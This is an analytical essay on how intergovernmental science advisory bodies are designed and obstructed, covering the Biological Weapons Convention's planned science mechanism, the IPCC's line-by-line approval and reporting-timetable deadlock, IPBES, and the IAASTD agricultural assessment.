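Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chaired the Working Group, wanted a special conference to adopt both mechanisms so that they could start work in 2025. His plan for the science review combined a Review Group open to all members with a Reporting Committee of 25 experts. Several delegations supported it on 10 December. Others asked how to choose the committee fairly, and some worried that countries without specialists to nominate would have no voice.

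On Thursday 12 December a smaller group of negotiators met in private, and that afternoon Meyer circulated three replacement paragraphs. Delegates expected to bargain late into the night, but CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reported the next morning that Russia had halted the talks. The dispute was about whether paragraph 16 applied to the two mechanisms. Russia read it as requiring the group to finish work on all its topics before either mechanism could go ahead.

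The wording partly supports this reading. Of these provisions, only paragraph 16 explains how the group's results reach the members, and it mentions a special conference only in connection with the finished report. But the Review Conference had put the mechanisms in separate paragraphs with their own instructions, which suggests it saw them as separate tasks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over that conference, told delegates on Friday that he disagreed with Russia's interpretation. His opinion carries weight, but the conference had not put it in writing.

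Meyer opened Friday's meeting with an angry speech. *Fifth Session closure* (CBW Events, 2024) called it, "with some certainty", the most furious its author had seen in international diplomacy. Meyer complained that the objection had come without warning, after the group had spent time and money trying to have the mechanisms ready by 2025. He said that if members had to finish every other item first, the mechanisms would be "born old", and developing countries would suffer most from the delay. He ended by apologising for having thought that the devil was only in the details, when it was also in the room.

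Delegates made nearly 40 statements, and many asked why the objector had not spoken up earlier. Delegates traditionally do not name a state in plenary for objecting in informal talks, which spares it from defending itself in public. Belgium, the last to speak, asked the objector to identify itself or repeat the objection. Meyer then closed the session without adopting even a procedural report. Russia later claimed it had raised its nameplate to speak before he brought down the gavel.

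### A special conference or a vote

Britain, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the treaty's depositaries (the governments that hold its official documents) would convene a special conference if a majority of members requested one. France had prepared a declaration for states to sign. But delegates at the conference would again try to decide by consensus, and Russia could repeat its objection.

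The rules of procedure also allow votes, but members had never held one. In the same period, the UN General Assembly created a panel on the effects of nuclear war by majority vote. CBW Events reported that most governments hesitated to hold a vote because they might be in the minority on another occasion. Moving the work to another forum would have avoided a vote, but it might have weakened the convention further.

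Members took none of these routes. When the annual Meeting of States Parties opened the following Monday, it had no agreed chair because all three regional groups had declined to nominate one. After quick consultations, a Bulgarian ambassador agreed to chair it just to get a report adopted. The meeting set dates for 2025 and held no general debate. It used about 25 minutes of the three days that members had paid for, according to CBW Events' *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024).

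### Russia's reasons

Russia's statement to that meeting (Vorontsov, 2024, *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*) listed a scientific advisory committee among Russian proposals for strengthening the convention, but did not mention Russia's objection. The committee would analyse scientific and technical developments and make recommendations to members.

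Above all, he wanted a legally binding protocol that covered every article of the convention and included effective verification. He said the overwhelming majority of members agreed. He answered governments that consider the convention unverifiable by citing expert groups which had found that verification could increase confidence in compliance. He also accused the United States of supporting a military biological programme in Ukraine and complained that Russia's concerns had gone unanswered. Russia had taken this charge to the UN Security Council in 2022, but the Council rejected it.

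Three months later, the Russian foreign ministry defended consensus in more general terms. In a statement that Nebenzia (2025) circulated in *Letter dated 24 March 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, the ministry argued that "only joint decisions taken by consensus" can reliably guarantee that states will comply in good faith. Russia made much the same argument at the General Assembly's disarmament committee later that year.

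This argument is stronger for inspections or mandatory declarations than for an advisory panel, whose reports would not oblige anyone to do anything.

A concern about the order of the work fits Russia's conduct better. Littlewood and Lentzos name Russia, China and Iran as the main advocates of a traditional arms control treaty, and say that a few members blame the convention's weaknesses mainly on the American decision of 2001. If other governments had obtained the science and cooperation mechanisms in 2025, they would have had less reason to make concessions on a binding protocol. Russia did not give this as its motive. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, took a harsher view, describing the convention's earlier meetings as opportunities for Russia to continue a campaign against the international system for controlling biological weapons.

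Both Iran and Russia objected, but CBW Events judged that Iran had a substantive position, while Russia seemed to be using procedure to prevent discussion of substance. Russia had also raised procedural objections at the 2023 annual meeting, which never adopted its rules. It claimed that observers should not criticise member states in official proceedings, and complained about remarks by NATO and the European Union. None of Russia's usual allies publicly endorsed what it did in December 2024.

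### The design under discussion since 2025

Meyer stayed on as chair and kept the two-part plan for science. Earlier proposals had favoured either a small selected panel or a body open to experts from every member state, and the plan gives both camps something they want by combining the two. The open Review Group should help with what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy, since no country is excluded, while the Reporting Committee is small enough to do detailed scientific work.

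The Review Conference would choose broad themes. The Review Group would meet in Geneva for four days a year. The Reporting Committee, with up to 25 members, would assess the science and prepare reports. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects. They would normally need 60 days' notice, but their members could agree to start sooner in urgent cases. Governments have long accepted that the experts should serve in a personal capacity.

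Members would have to contribute more money to fund the measures under discussion. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) puts the estimated cost of the first phase of all the measures at two to three times the convention's current budget. But many finance ministries try to hold their contributions to international bodies at zero growth.

Governments disagree about whether the experts themselves should have to reach consensus. In February 2026 some delegations asked for consensus reports, though many of them would accept a text that set out differing views. Others warned that tight rules on reporting would hinder the scientists. If all 25 members have to agree on every finding, any one of them can keep a conclusion out of the report, and no government needs to object to it later. Recording disagreements instead would let dissenters add their views without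 removing findings.

Delegates found this hard to discuss partly because few of them knew how scientific advice works. Several organisations had helped diplomats learn about it before the 2022 conference, but CBW Events estimated that, after three years of routine changes in postings, perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still attending.

A similar argument concerns how long the mechanism should last. One option was for it to continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, and the other was for each Review Conference to renew it. Under the consensus rule, a single supporter could block its closure under the first option, while a single opponent could end it after five years under the second. The August 2026 draft gives the Review Conference the decision on renewal, but delegates left open whether the text should require consensus.

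Delegates also argued about conflicts of interest. The draft would require experts to declare them, but delegates could not agree on what should happen if an expert failed to, or whether the government that nominated the expert would be at fault.

### How the chemical weapons treaty avoids the problem

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has a standing organisation in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its Article VIII provides for a Scientific Advisory Board and makes the OPCW's Director-General responsible for it. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General consults those governments before appointing members for their expertise. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the board has 25 members who serve rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and sexes.

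| | Chemical weapons Scientific Advisory Board | Proposed biological weapons Reporting Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Article VIII of the treaty | A decision by the Review Conference |
| Size | 25 | Up to 25 |
| Role of members | Serve in a personal capacity | Serve in a personal capacity |
| Choice of members | The Director-General appoints them | The Review Conference adopts a list, under the plan gaining support in February 2026 |
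| Duration | Permanent under the treaty | The Review Conference decides on renewal |

Governments agreed to the chemical weapons board when they joined the treaty. No state can veto an appointment, and the board does not need a new mandate every five years. An organisation also supports the board, while the biological committee would depend on a support unit that needs more staff.

In August 2025, Meyer proposed adapting the appointment method to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Convention has no Director-General, so he suggested that the President of the Review Conference select the experts from governments' nominations. CBW Events' *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025) reported that no delegation spoke against this, although some thought it might burden the President.

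By February 2026 delegates were moving towards a different procedure. The mechanism's chair would consult governments and compile a list of names, which the Review Conference would adopt as a package. This makes it harder for a state to block individual names, but one state can still hold up the whole list. The chair would also need to compile the first list before the conference had created the mechanism, so delegates would probably need a one-off arrangement to begin.

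At a UNIDIR event in August 2026, speakers drawing on experience from several advisory bodies said that openly recording experts' disagreements in a final report can be legitimate and is often more useful than hiding them. Their advice is directly relevant to the dispute over consensus, but diplomats still have to write the rule.

### The August 2026 session and the December deadline

The 2022 conference had urged the group to finish before the end of 2025. The group did not finish in time, and Meyer announced an extra session for February 2026 when the December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the end of the February session, delegates had marked about 75 percent of the draft as agreed, either formally (in green) or informally (in yellow).

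When the group met again from 17 to 21 August, Meyer set aside the questions of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting so that work on other matters could continue. A week earlier, Iranian and Russian ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums and had named the convention among them, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

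The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an unofficial automatic transcript, shows how Russia used one part of the package to bargain over another. On 18 August Meyer asked delegates to confirm a paragraph on the science mechanism's chair and vice-chairs. Russia said it would agree once paragraph 16 of a different annex was also marked green, and gave the same reason for not confirming a reserve list of up to ten experts. In the February draft, the paragraph with that number listed measures for later talks on verification to consider, and was separate from the paragraph 16 that caused the breakdown in 2024. If the numbering had not changed, Russia was holding up science text to secure text on verification. Russia argued that governments had already informally agreed all the yellow passages, and said it would confirm them if other delegations did the same.

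The United States raised obstacles too. It was the only country that day to reject any wording on fair geographical representation and gender balance among the science experts. It also opposed letting donors that are not members of the convention, such as the European Union, contribute to the cooperation fund. The Netherlands had warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

Delegates resolved a dispute about how often the science mechanism should report. Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted its advice to go to the five-yearly Review Conference. Britain replied that holding five annual reports until the conference would seriously undermine their value. On 19 August a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise in which the Review Group would report to members every year and the Review Conference would receive a compilation of those reports.

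By the end of the session, green and yellow text covered 93.5 percent of the draft. The figure overstates how close the group was to agreement, because members had accepted each paragraph on the understanding that they would agree on the whole document later. The remaining text included old disputes about export controls and economic sanctions, and the two issues Meyer had set aside. Bencini told delegates on his last working day in Geneva that he was optimistic but that, without an agreement, "the whole process risks imploding."

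The Working Group will hold its final session on 7–11 December 2026, followed by the annual meeting on 14–16 December, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. If members agree on a report, the Tenth Review Conference can create the science mechanism in 2027, two years after Meyer's original target. Meyer has warned that unless the report allows that conference to put the measures into effect at once, some may have to wait until the next one in 2032.

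Some individual delegates have begun to discuss moving the science review elsewhere if the talks fail. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. A science panel under that treaty would not need a matching cooperation mechanism, but it would offer less to the developing countries that want one.

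## The climate panel: governments inside the process

Governments would partly run the science body on biological weapons that diplomats in Geneva are still designing. The IPCC has worked in roughly this way since 1988. Its member governments decide what it studies, elect its leading scientists, approve its summaries and provide most of its money. An objecting state can use each of these powers to slow it down.

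### Why governments created their own panel

Climate science had an international advisory group before the IPCC. In 1985 scientists at a conference in Villach, Austria, warned that greenhouse gases could cause more warming in the next century than humans had ever experienced, and urged governments to start considering responses. The following year the WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions formed the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. These sponsors picked its few members themselves, and governments did not approve what the group wrote.

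The United States pressed for a body in which governments would take part. Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the panel's origins describes a divided US administration. Some officials wanted to move towards a climate treaty, while others, notably in the Department of Energy, thought the science was too uncertain and distrusted the small advisory group of experts, which answered to no government. Both sides could accept an intergovernmental panel because it let work on climate change continue without committing anyone to a treaty. The advisory group had little money and soon faded away.

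The WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the Assembly asked for assessments of climate change and of "realistic response strategies". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recounts that the panel's original task also included recommendations and possible elements of a future climate convention. The panel's current rules require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". Governments therefore asked for more advice in 1988 than they would accept now. One likely reason is that they have negotiated under a separate climate treaty since 1992 and no longer need the panel to suggest treaty terms.

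### One report, step by step

The IPCC is now in its seventh assessment cycle. Each cycle produces three main reports, written by separate working groups on the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (reducing emissions). A shorter synthesis report then combines them. Every working group report has long technical chapters and a summary for policymakers, which is the only part most people read.

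| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Selected experts draft an outline | Governments, by consensus |
| Author selection | Governments and observer organisations nominate experts | The Bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments |
| Drafting | Authors | Authors |
| Review | Outside experts and governments send comments | Authors, who must answer the comments |
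| Approval of the summary | Authors present a draft, and delegates propose changes | Governments, sentence by sentence and by consensus |
| Acceptance of the chapters | Authors | Governments, who accept the chapters as a whole |

**Scoping.** Scientists met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 to draft outlines for the three reports, and governments agreed the outlines in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained afterwards that delegates had tried to remove important scientific terms. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports her saying that they had challenged, replaced or deleted "Paris Agreement", "fossil fuels" and the usual abbreviation for national climate pledges. Authors can still write about fossil fuels if an outline does not mention them, but a government that dislikes what they write can later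 argue that it falls outside the agreed scope.

The Bureau chooses authors for their expertise and also tries to balance regions, disciplines and sexes. Just over half the lead authors and editors of the next reports come from developing countries or economies in transition, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report. But at a session in Bangkok in March 2026, Panama, India and Saudi Arabia argued that an even split between developed and developing countries is unfair because the group of developing countries is much larger. Russia called the latest selection unfair to its government and wanted the panel to take account of governments' recommendations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026).

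Hundreds of unpaid authors assess published research and write the first draft, in which governments have no say. The authors reach conclusions through discussion instead of voting. They express uncertainty in fixed terms tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. Bommasani notes that a report may also describe alternative interpretations, so a finding can stay in even if one author disagrees. Negotiators on biological weapons have not yet agreed on a similar rule for their own experts.

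Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the final draft of the summary. The authors decide what to change.

**Approval and acceptance.** Delegates and authors then meet for several days. The chair puts each sentence of the summary on a screen, and any delegation may ask for a different word, a caveat or a deletion. The authors say whether the chapters support the change. If delegates cannot agree, a smaller group looks for wording. Under the panel's rules, members must use "all best endeavors" to reach consensus, and in practice a text does not pass while a government still objects. Governments then accept the chapters without going through them line by line. The authors may adjust the chapters to keep them consistent with the approved summary.

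### The emissions figures cut in 2014

The best-known deletion happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment. They removed figures that sorted countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China, had grown very quickly since 2000, but emissions per person were still far higher in rich countries.

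Each way of presenting the numbers supported somebody's position in the negotiations for the climate agreement that governments were due to conclude in Paris in 2015. Delegates also had a scientific reason to be careful. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* points out that emissions differ between countries for reasons other than income, such as energy efficiency policies. The delegates ran short of time without agreeing, and the material was removed entirely.

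The approved summary showed emissions by type of gas and by economic sector, but not by income group. It attributed the growth in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to economic and population growth "globally", which was accurate but did not show where most of that growth had occurred. The analysis deleted from the approved summary remained in the technical summary and the chapters, which showed, for example, that median emissions per person in high-income countries were almost ten times those in low-income countries.

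Governments cut even more from the part of the same summary on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that month that they had removed almost three-quarters of the text. He wrote that only sentences no government found uncomfortable remained, and that one or two delegations had been enough to get some examples deleted.

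Carbon Brief reported concern that the episode would cast doubt on the panel's remit to inform policy without prescribing it. David Victor, a political scientist who helped write the report, thought the argument showed how far apart industrialised and emerging countries were. He said that stabilising the climate would be impossible unless both groups acted.

### How much approval usually changes

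Stavins and other authors mostly wrote about sessions that went badly. *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024), by a researcher who has studied the panel for 15 years, describes deleted sections and open conflict between scientists and delegates, but here it also relies on media reports and authors' accounts. These accounts show that governments sometimes remove findings, but not how often.

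Katharine Mach and three colleagues tried to measure the effect more systematically in a 2016 article for *Science Advances*. They compared drafts of several summaries with the versions that governments approved. Government review and approval usually lengthened the text, by 17 to 53 percent in recent assessments, but politically sensitive passages on which delegates failed to agree became shorter. In the one summary that the researchers followed through every stage of revision, most of the changes came before the approval session, when the authors responded to governments' written comments. In the session, delegates mainly asked for more examples, closer links to policy and finer distinctions in how the experts expressed their judgement.

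These results are evidence against the view that approval mainly strips out science. But a word count cannot show whether the most important sentence survived, and added examples can make a warning less clear. Several of the researchers had also helped to run the working group on impacts, so they were not outsiders. Their findings are compatible with the complaints about 2014, because both suggest that governments delete text mainly where it bears on how countries should share the burden of cutting emissions.

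### The refusal to "welcome" a report in 2018

In October 2018 governments approved a special report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming. Countries had requested it through the UN climate convention when they adopted the Paris Agreement. The United States joined the consensus but said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

Two months later the convention's members met in Katowice, Poland. Most delegations wanted a paragraph that would "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would accept only "note", which would acknowledge the report without approving of it. The convention works by consensus, so the four could block the stronger wording, and the convention's science committee dropped the paragraph. The following week ministers agreed on a compromise in which the conference welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited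 countries to use it.

The dispute did not change the report's text, and the news coverage may have brought its findings to more people. But it showed that governments can approve a summary in one forum and distance themselves from it in another, even though all four governments had been able to object to individual sentences in October.

### Three years without a timetable

The current dispute is about when the next reports will appear. Robert Vautard, the French scientist who co-chairs the working group on physical science, says governments normally settle this in "a matter of minutes". In earlier cycles, they agreed the dates between seven and 23 months after the cycle began, by Carbon Brief's count. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and in December 2026, almost three and a half years later, governments still had not agreed dates for its three main reports.

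The dates matter because of the global stocktake, in which countries review their collective progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. The second stocktake ends at a climate conference in November 2028. Reports published before then can influence countries' next emissions targets and decisions on climate finance. When countries completed the first stocktake in 2023, they invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with later ones.

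Members first discussed the dates in Istanbul in January 2024. Most governments agreed on a faster schedule, but a few "strenuously objected", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*. Meetings in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok also failed to settle the dates. The Hangzhou session ended more than 30 hours late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In Lima the co-chairs offered a compromise with longer review periods, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025) found both sides as entrenched as before.

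Neither side consistently asked for more time to talk. At the Bangkok session, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Kenya and others insisted on adding the timetable to the draft agenda. Governments that wanted early reports answered that many small island states had stayed away because they did not expect the subject to come up. India and its partners then supported a task group, open to all members, to work on the dates before the next session. Belgium, Chile, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama and others rejected it, and many of them preferred informal consultations led by the chair.

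By October 2026, when the panel met in Addis Ababa, delegates had reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, published by the Third World Network, a campaign group that often defends developing countries' positions, lists them:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
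| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The co-chairs had proposed the first option, and the third came from submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. The two options differ by nine months for the impacts report and ten months for the mitigation report. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus favoured publishing both reports in 2029, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). Jim Skea, the panel's British chair, suspended the session without a decision.

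### The case for waiting and the replies

The governments that want later dates argue mainly that poorer countries need the time. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Researchers in developing countries often take longer to get their work into journals, so an early cut-off date leaves more of it out. Their governments also have few officials to read thousands of pages, and under the proposed schedule they would have to review more than one report at once.

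India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, connects this to the content of the reports. He says the models the IPCC uses to compare future emissions neglect rich countries' historical responsibility and poor countries' need to develop. IPCC author Aditi Mukherji made a scientific case for a long cycle in Hindustan Times' *Even in the debate over the timeline of climate reports*. She argued that researchers know much less about which adaptation measures work than about cutting emissions, and should concentrate on filling that gap. She added that rich countries did not need another report to know they should reduce emissions quickly.

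Russia and Saudi Arabia also object on principle to tying the schedule to a negotiation. Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that this could let others use the science "to advance a predetermined climate policy agenda". It said that describing the dispute as a confrontation with oil producers was a "deliberate misrepresentation". Saudi Arabia said the workplan should not follow the political priorities of "a select group".

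Supporters of the earlier dates dispute most of these points. The co-chairs said they had overlapped the reviews on purpose, so that experts could read the drafts together. Skea pointed out that the panel's rules call for coordination with related international meetings where possible. Saint Kitts and Nevis denied that the schedule was rushed, noting that this cycle has fewer special reports than the last one. Luxembourg added that the sixth assessment was a poor standard for comparison because the pandemic had delayed it.

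The Least Developed Countries group, which negotiates for many of the world's poorest states, wants the reports in time for the stocktake. Its chair, Adao Soares Barbosa, called the delay "a betrayal to vulnerable developing countries". This weakens the claim that waiting would serve poor countries in general, because his members have some of the smallest scientific communities and delegations. The practical problem is still real, and in Addis Ababa delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one. The panel's secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. The proposal lapsed because governments could not agree on the dates or the budget.

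Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate. Both can be true of the same coalition because its members have different interests. Saudi Arabia and Russia have an interest in delay because they sell oil and gas, and an up-to-date mitigation report would increase the pressure on them during the stocktake. Kenya has no comparable interest.

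Both sides may overestimate how much the reports' dates will matter. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the climate convention, thinks that even reports published in 2028 will arrive rather late for countries to consider them properly. He doesn't expect them to change how governments calculate their basic interests. If the reports come later still, countries can submit other sources, such as UNEP's annual comparison of pledges with the cuts needed. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, fears that this would also let in weaker science.

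### From the timetable to the budget

As long as the different schedules required the same meetings, governments could fund the panel one year at a time. The schedules begin to diverge in 2027, so members could not fully plan that year's spending without choosing one. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) says the failure in Addis Ababa left the panel with a "serious funding crisis". Nearly 120 of the assessment's 664 authors responded with an open letter promising to keep working.

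Governments reconvened online and agreed a budget for 2027 early on 4 December. They postponed talks on the timetable to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea welcomed the result as a sign of the panel's resilience. But Vautard called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work could continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* reported that the deal left some meetings needed to prepare the main reports without money until governments decide on the dates.

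Outsiders cannot easily tell which governments are responsible for a delay. The sessions are closed, and the panel's draft minutes do not name speakers. The public knows who said what mainly because Earth Negotiations Bulletin has reporters in the room. In Bangkok, Germany and France asked for a fuller record. Saudi Arabia opposed giving the number of speakers on each side, arguing that every member's view carries equal weight, and India said that such numbers do not matter in a body that works by consensus. The panel could not approve its minutes and postponed them to the next session.

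### The United States withdraws

The United States has gone from pressing for the panel's creation to leaving it. In August 2024, under President Biden, it was among the majority that supported early reports, according to Changemakr Asia's *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*. Six months later, the Trump administration sent nobody to Hangzhou (Gourlay, 2025, *IPCC's next assessment report stuck after contentious talks, including on carbon removals*). Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report* mentioned reports that the administration had withdrawn both officials and federal scientists from the discussions. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations that he considered contrary to American interests.

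Reuters calls the United States the panel's biggest funder. The US departure is serious because the IPCC relies on voluntary contributions and had already spent more than it received in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 the secretariat projected that the panel would run out of cash by the end of 2028, the year most governments want it to finish the three main reports. South Korea promised to double its contribution for the year, and Sweden promised to increase its own by 150 percent. The Netherlands suggested using the UN's scale of payments, which reflects what each country can afford, as a guide to how much members should give.

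The withdrawal had less effect on who does the panel's work. Kate Calvin, an American scientist, was still co-chairing the mitigation group in March 2026, and another American, Ko Barrett, was the panel's interim secretary that autumn. Observer organisations can also nominate authors, so American researchers do not need their government's nomination. The withdrawal deprives the panel of money and of a large government's commitment to the findings, but it also means that the United States has given up its chance to object to sentences in the next summaries during the approval sessions.

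### Does approval bind governments or let them obstruct?

Defenders of line-by-line approval say that it commits governments to the findings. The German news agency dpa explains in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026) that once governments accept a report, they all recognise it as the factual basis for their discussions. Hare gives an example from the first stocktake, when IPCC authors took part in workshops and could answer governments that disputed the evidence. The authors established that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5-degree goal and that many ways of cutting emissions were fairly cheap. International courts have also cited the reports.

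The events of 2018 show the limits of this commitment. Approval does not legally oblige a government to do anything, or even to speak well of the report. But other states can remind a delegation that it agreed to the sentence it is now disputing. Governments did not have to accept UNEP's *One Atmosphere* or WHO's report on the origins of COVID-19 in this way, so they could ignore or reject them more easily.

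The procedure lets a few states weaken a summary, but the authors limit how far they can go. A delegation can insist on leaving material out, as several did in 2014, but it cannot easily insert a claim that the chapters contradict.

Authors can tell a delegate that a sentence is factually wrong, but they have no such check on dates and budgets. A state can object to a schedule, or prefer a date such as July 2029, without disputing any evidence, and it can present its objection as concern for quality. The timetable dispute has so far given a small group of states more power over the seventh assessment than line-by-line approval usually does, and some of them want to extend that power. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia proposed that the panel take every decision by consensus, including procedural ones. India also wanted no decision without consensus, while the Netherlands opposed any wider consensus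 requirement.

### What the biodiversity platform copied and changed

In 2012 governments created IPBES to do for biodiversity what the IPCC does for climate. They copied the IPCC's plenary and line-by-line approval. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the plenary of each body also sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and the role of experts.

The founders also had IPBES produce separate assessments on subjects that governments and environmental treaties request, such as pollination or invasive species, instead of one set of reports in a long cycle. A delay to one assessment therefore need not hold up the others. A panel of 25 experts, five from each UN region, oversees the science and selects the authors, which gives developing regions a guaranteed majority. Besides publishing reports, IPBES trains researchers and helps governments use its findings,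 which makes membership more useful to countries with few specialists.

From the start, IPBES made indigenous and local knowledge part of its work alongside published research. In Bangkok, several IPCC members asked their own panel to do more of this. But IPBES also depends on voluntary contributions and consensus, and the United States withdrew from it as well as from the IPCC in January 2026.

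## Genetically modified crops: an assessment finished without its main critics

The IPCC and IPBES have only governments as members. By contrast, the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which ended in 2008, gave half the seats on the bureau that oversaw it to companies, farmers, consumer groups, campaigners, and research and international institutions. The biotechnology companies withdrew before the end, and three governments that had helped to pay for the work refused to endorse it in full.

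### How a dispute about GM crops became an assessment of all farming

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries DNA that scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species so that the plant resists insects or survives a weedkiller. In 2002 people were arguing fiercely about these crops, particularly in Europe. Opponents feared that the crops would harm health and the environment and give companies control over seed. Many scientists and companies thought these opponents were denying poor farmers a useful technology.

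The World Bank had been talking with companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) about how well scientists understood GM crops. According to IAASTD's *Global Summary for Decision Makers*, these talks prompted the Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to begin consulting in August 2002 on whether the world needed an assessment of farm science. More than 800 people took part in eleven meetings during 2003. Governments endorsed the plan in Nairobi in September 2004, and five other international bodies, including UNEP and WHO, joined the Bank and the FAO as sponsors.

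By then the assessment's question had widened to how farming knowledge and technology of every kind could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural life and health, and make development sustainable. The bureau added farmers' traditional knowledge, markets, trade and institutions to the scope. Scoones (2008) writes in *Global Engagements with Global Assessments* that some participants wanted to keep to science and technology but lost the argument. In his view, the wide scope let people ask which mix of technologies suited different farmers, instead of whether GM crops were good or bad.

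The original dispute continued. Many NGOs suspected that the assessment was a front for promoting GM crops and that their participation would make the result look fair. An industry-funded group that promotes the crops expected a scientific assessment of them, and Scoones thinks it hoped this would prove them useful. One of the two co-chairs told him that the early meetings were difficult because "No one trusted anyone else", and that one participant kept walking out.

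### Sixty seats and 400 authors

The bureau had 60 members besides the co-chairs.

| Group | Seats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 30 | Elected by region |
| Private sector | 6 | Syngenta, Unilever |
| NGOs | 6 | Greenpeace International, Pesticide Action Network |
| Farmers' and producers' groups | 6 | International Federation of Agricultural Producers |
| Consumer groups | 4 | Consumers International |
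| Research and international institutions | 8 | World Conservation Union, Third World Academy of Sciences |

All these groups could nominate authors, and the bureau chose about 400, who served in a personal capacity. They wrote a global report, five regional reports and a synthesis. Anyone could comment online on two drafts. Governments then accepted the full reports and approved the summaries line by line, as they do at the IPCC. The summaries were to contain options for action but no recommendations.

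Robert Watson, a former chief scientist at the World Bank who had worked on the IPCC, directed the assessment. Scoones puts its budget at more than 15 million dollars. The Global Environment Facility, a fund that co-sponsored the assessment, recorded a total of 10.82 million at completion, including its own 3 million (GEF 2010), so the two figures may cover different contributions. Press reports and campaigners often mentioned 4,000 scientists, ten times the number of authors. Scoones cites an estimate of just over 900 people for authors, reviewers and consultation participants together.

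Companies and NGOs had equal numbers on the bureau, but the NGOs worked hard to gain more influence outside it. In 2004, Pesticide Action Network's North American branch urged sympathetic experts to seek nomination as authors. In 2006, Greenpeace's bureau member asked a wide network to review the first draft, and the campaigners published a guide to its weak points. They also used their website and mailing lists to ask for success stories about sustainable farming, because the rules allowed evidence from outside scientific journals.

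NGO participants had some success in a dispute over computer models. Economists at a research institute in Washington had planned to use their model of world food markets to compare several possible futures. The NGO participants complained that its assumptions excluded the kinds of farming they favoured. Several African authors also disliked the scenarios, which they felt had come from Washington. Peer reviewers were heavily critical, and the bureau eventually replaced the planned chapter with a simpler set of projections.

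### What the reports said about GM crops

The reports did not call for a ban. The global summary's key findings listed biotechnology among the techniques that could help farmers use resources more efficiently. The summary also said that some problems, such as livestock diseases, would need mainly new technology.

The most disputed passage, about a page long, was in IAASTD's *Executive Summary of the Synthesis Report*. It described conventional breeding and the industrial use of modified organisms in closed facilities as widely accepted, and GM crops in open fields as much more contentious. Data from some years and some crops showed yield gains of 10 to 33 percent in some places and losses in others. The summary said that assessment was lagging behind the technology and that the information could be "anecdotal and contradictory".

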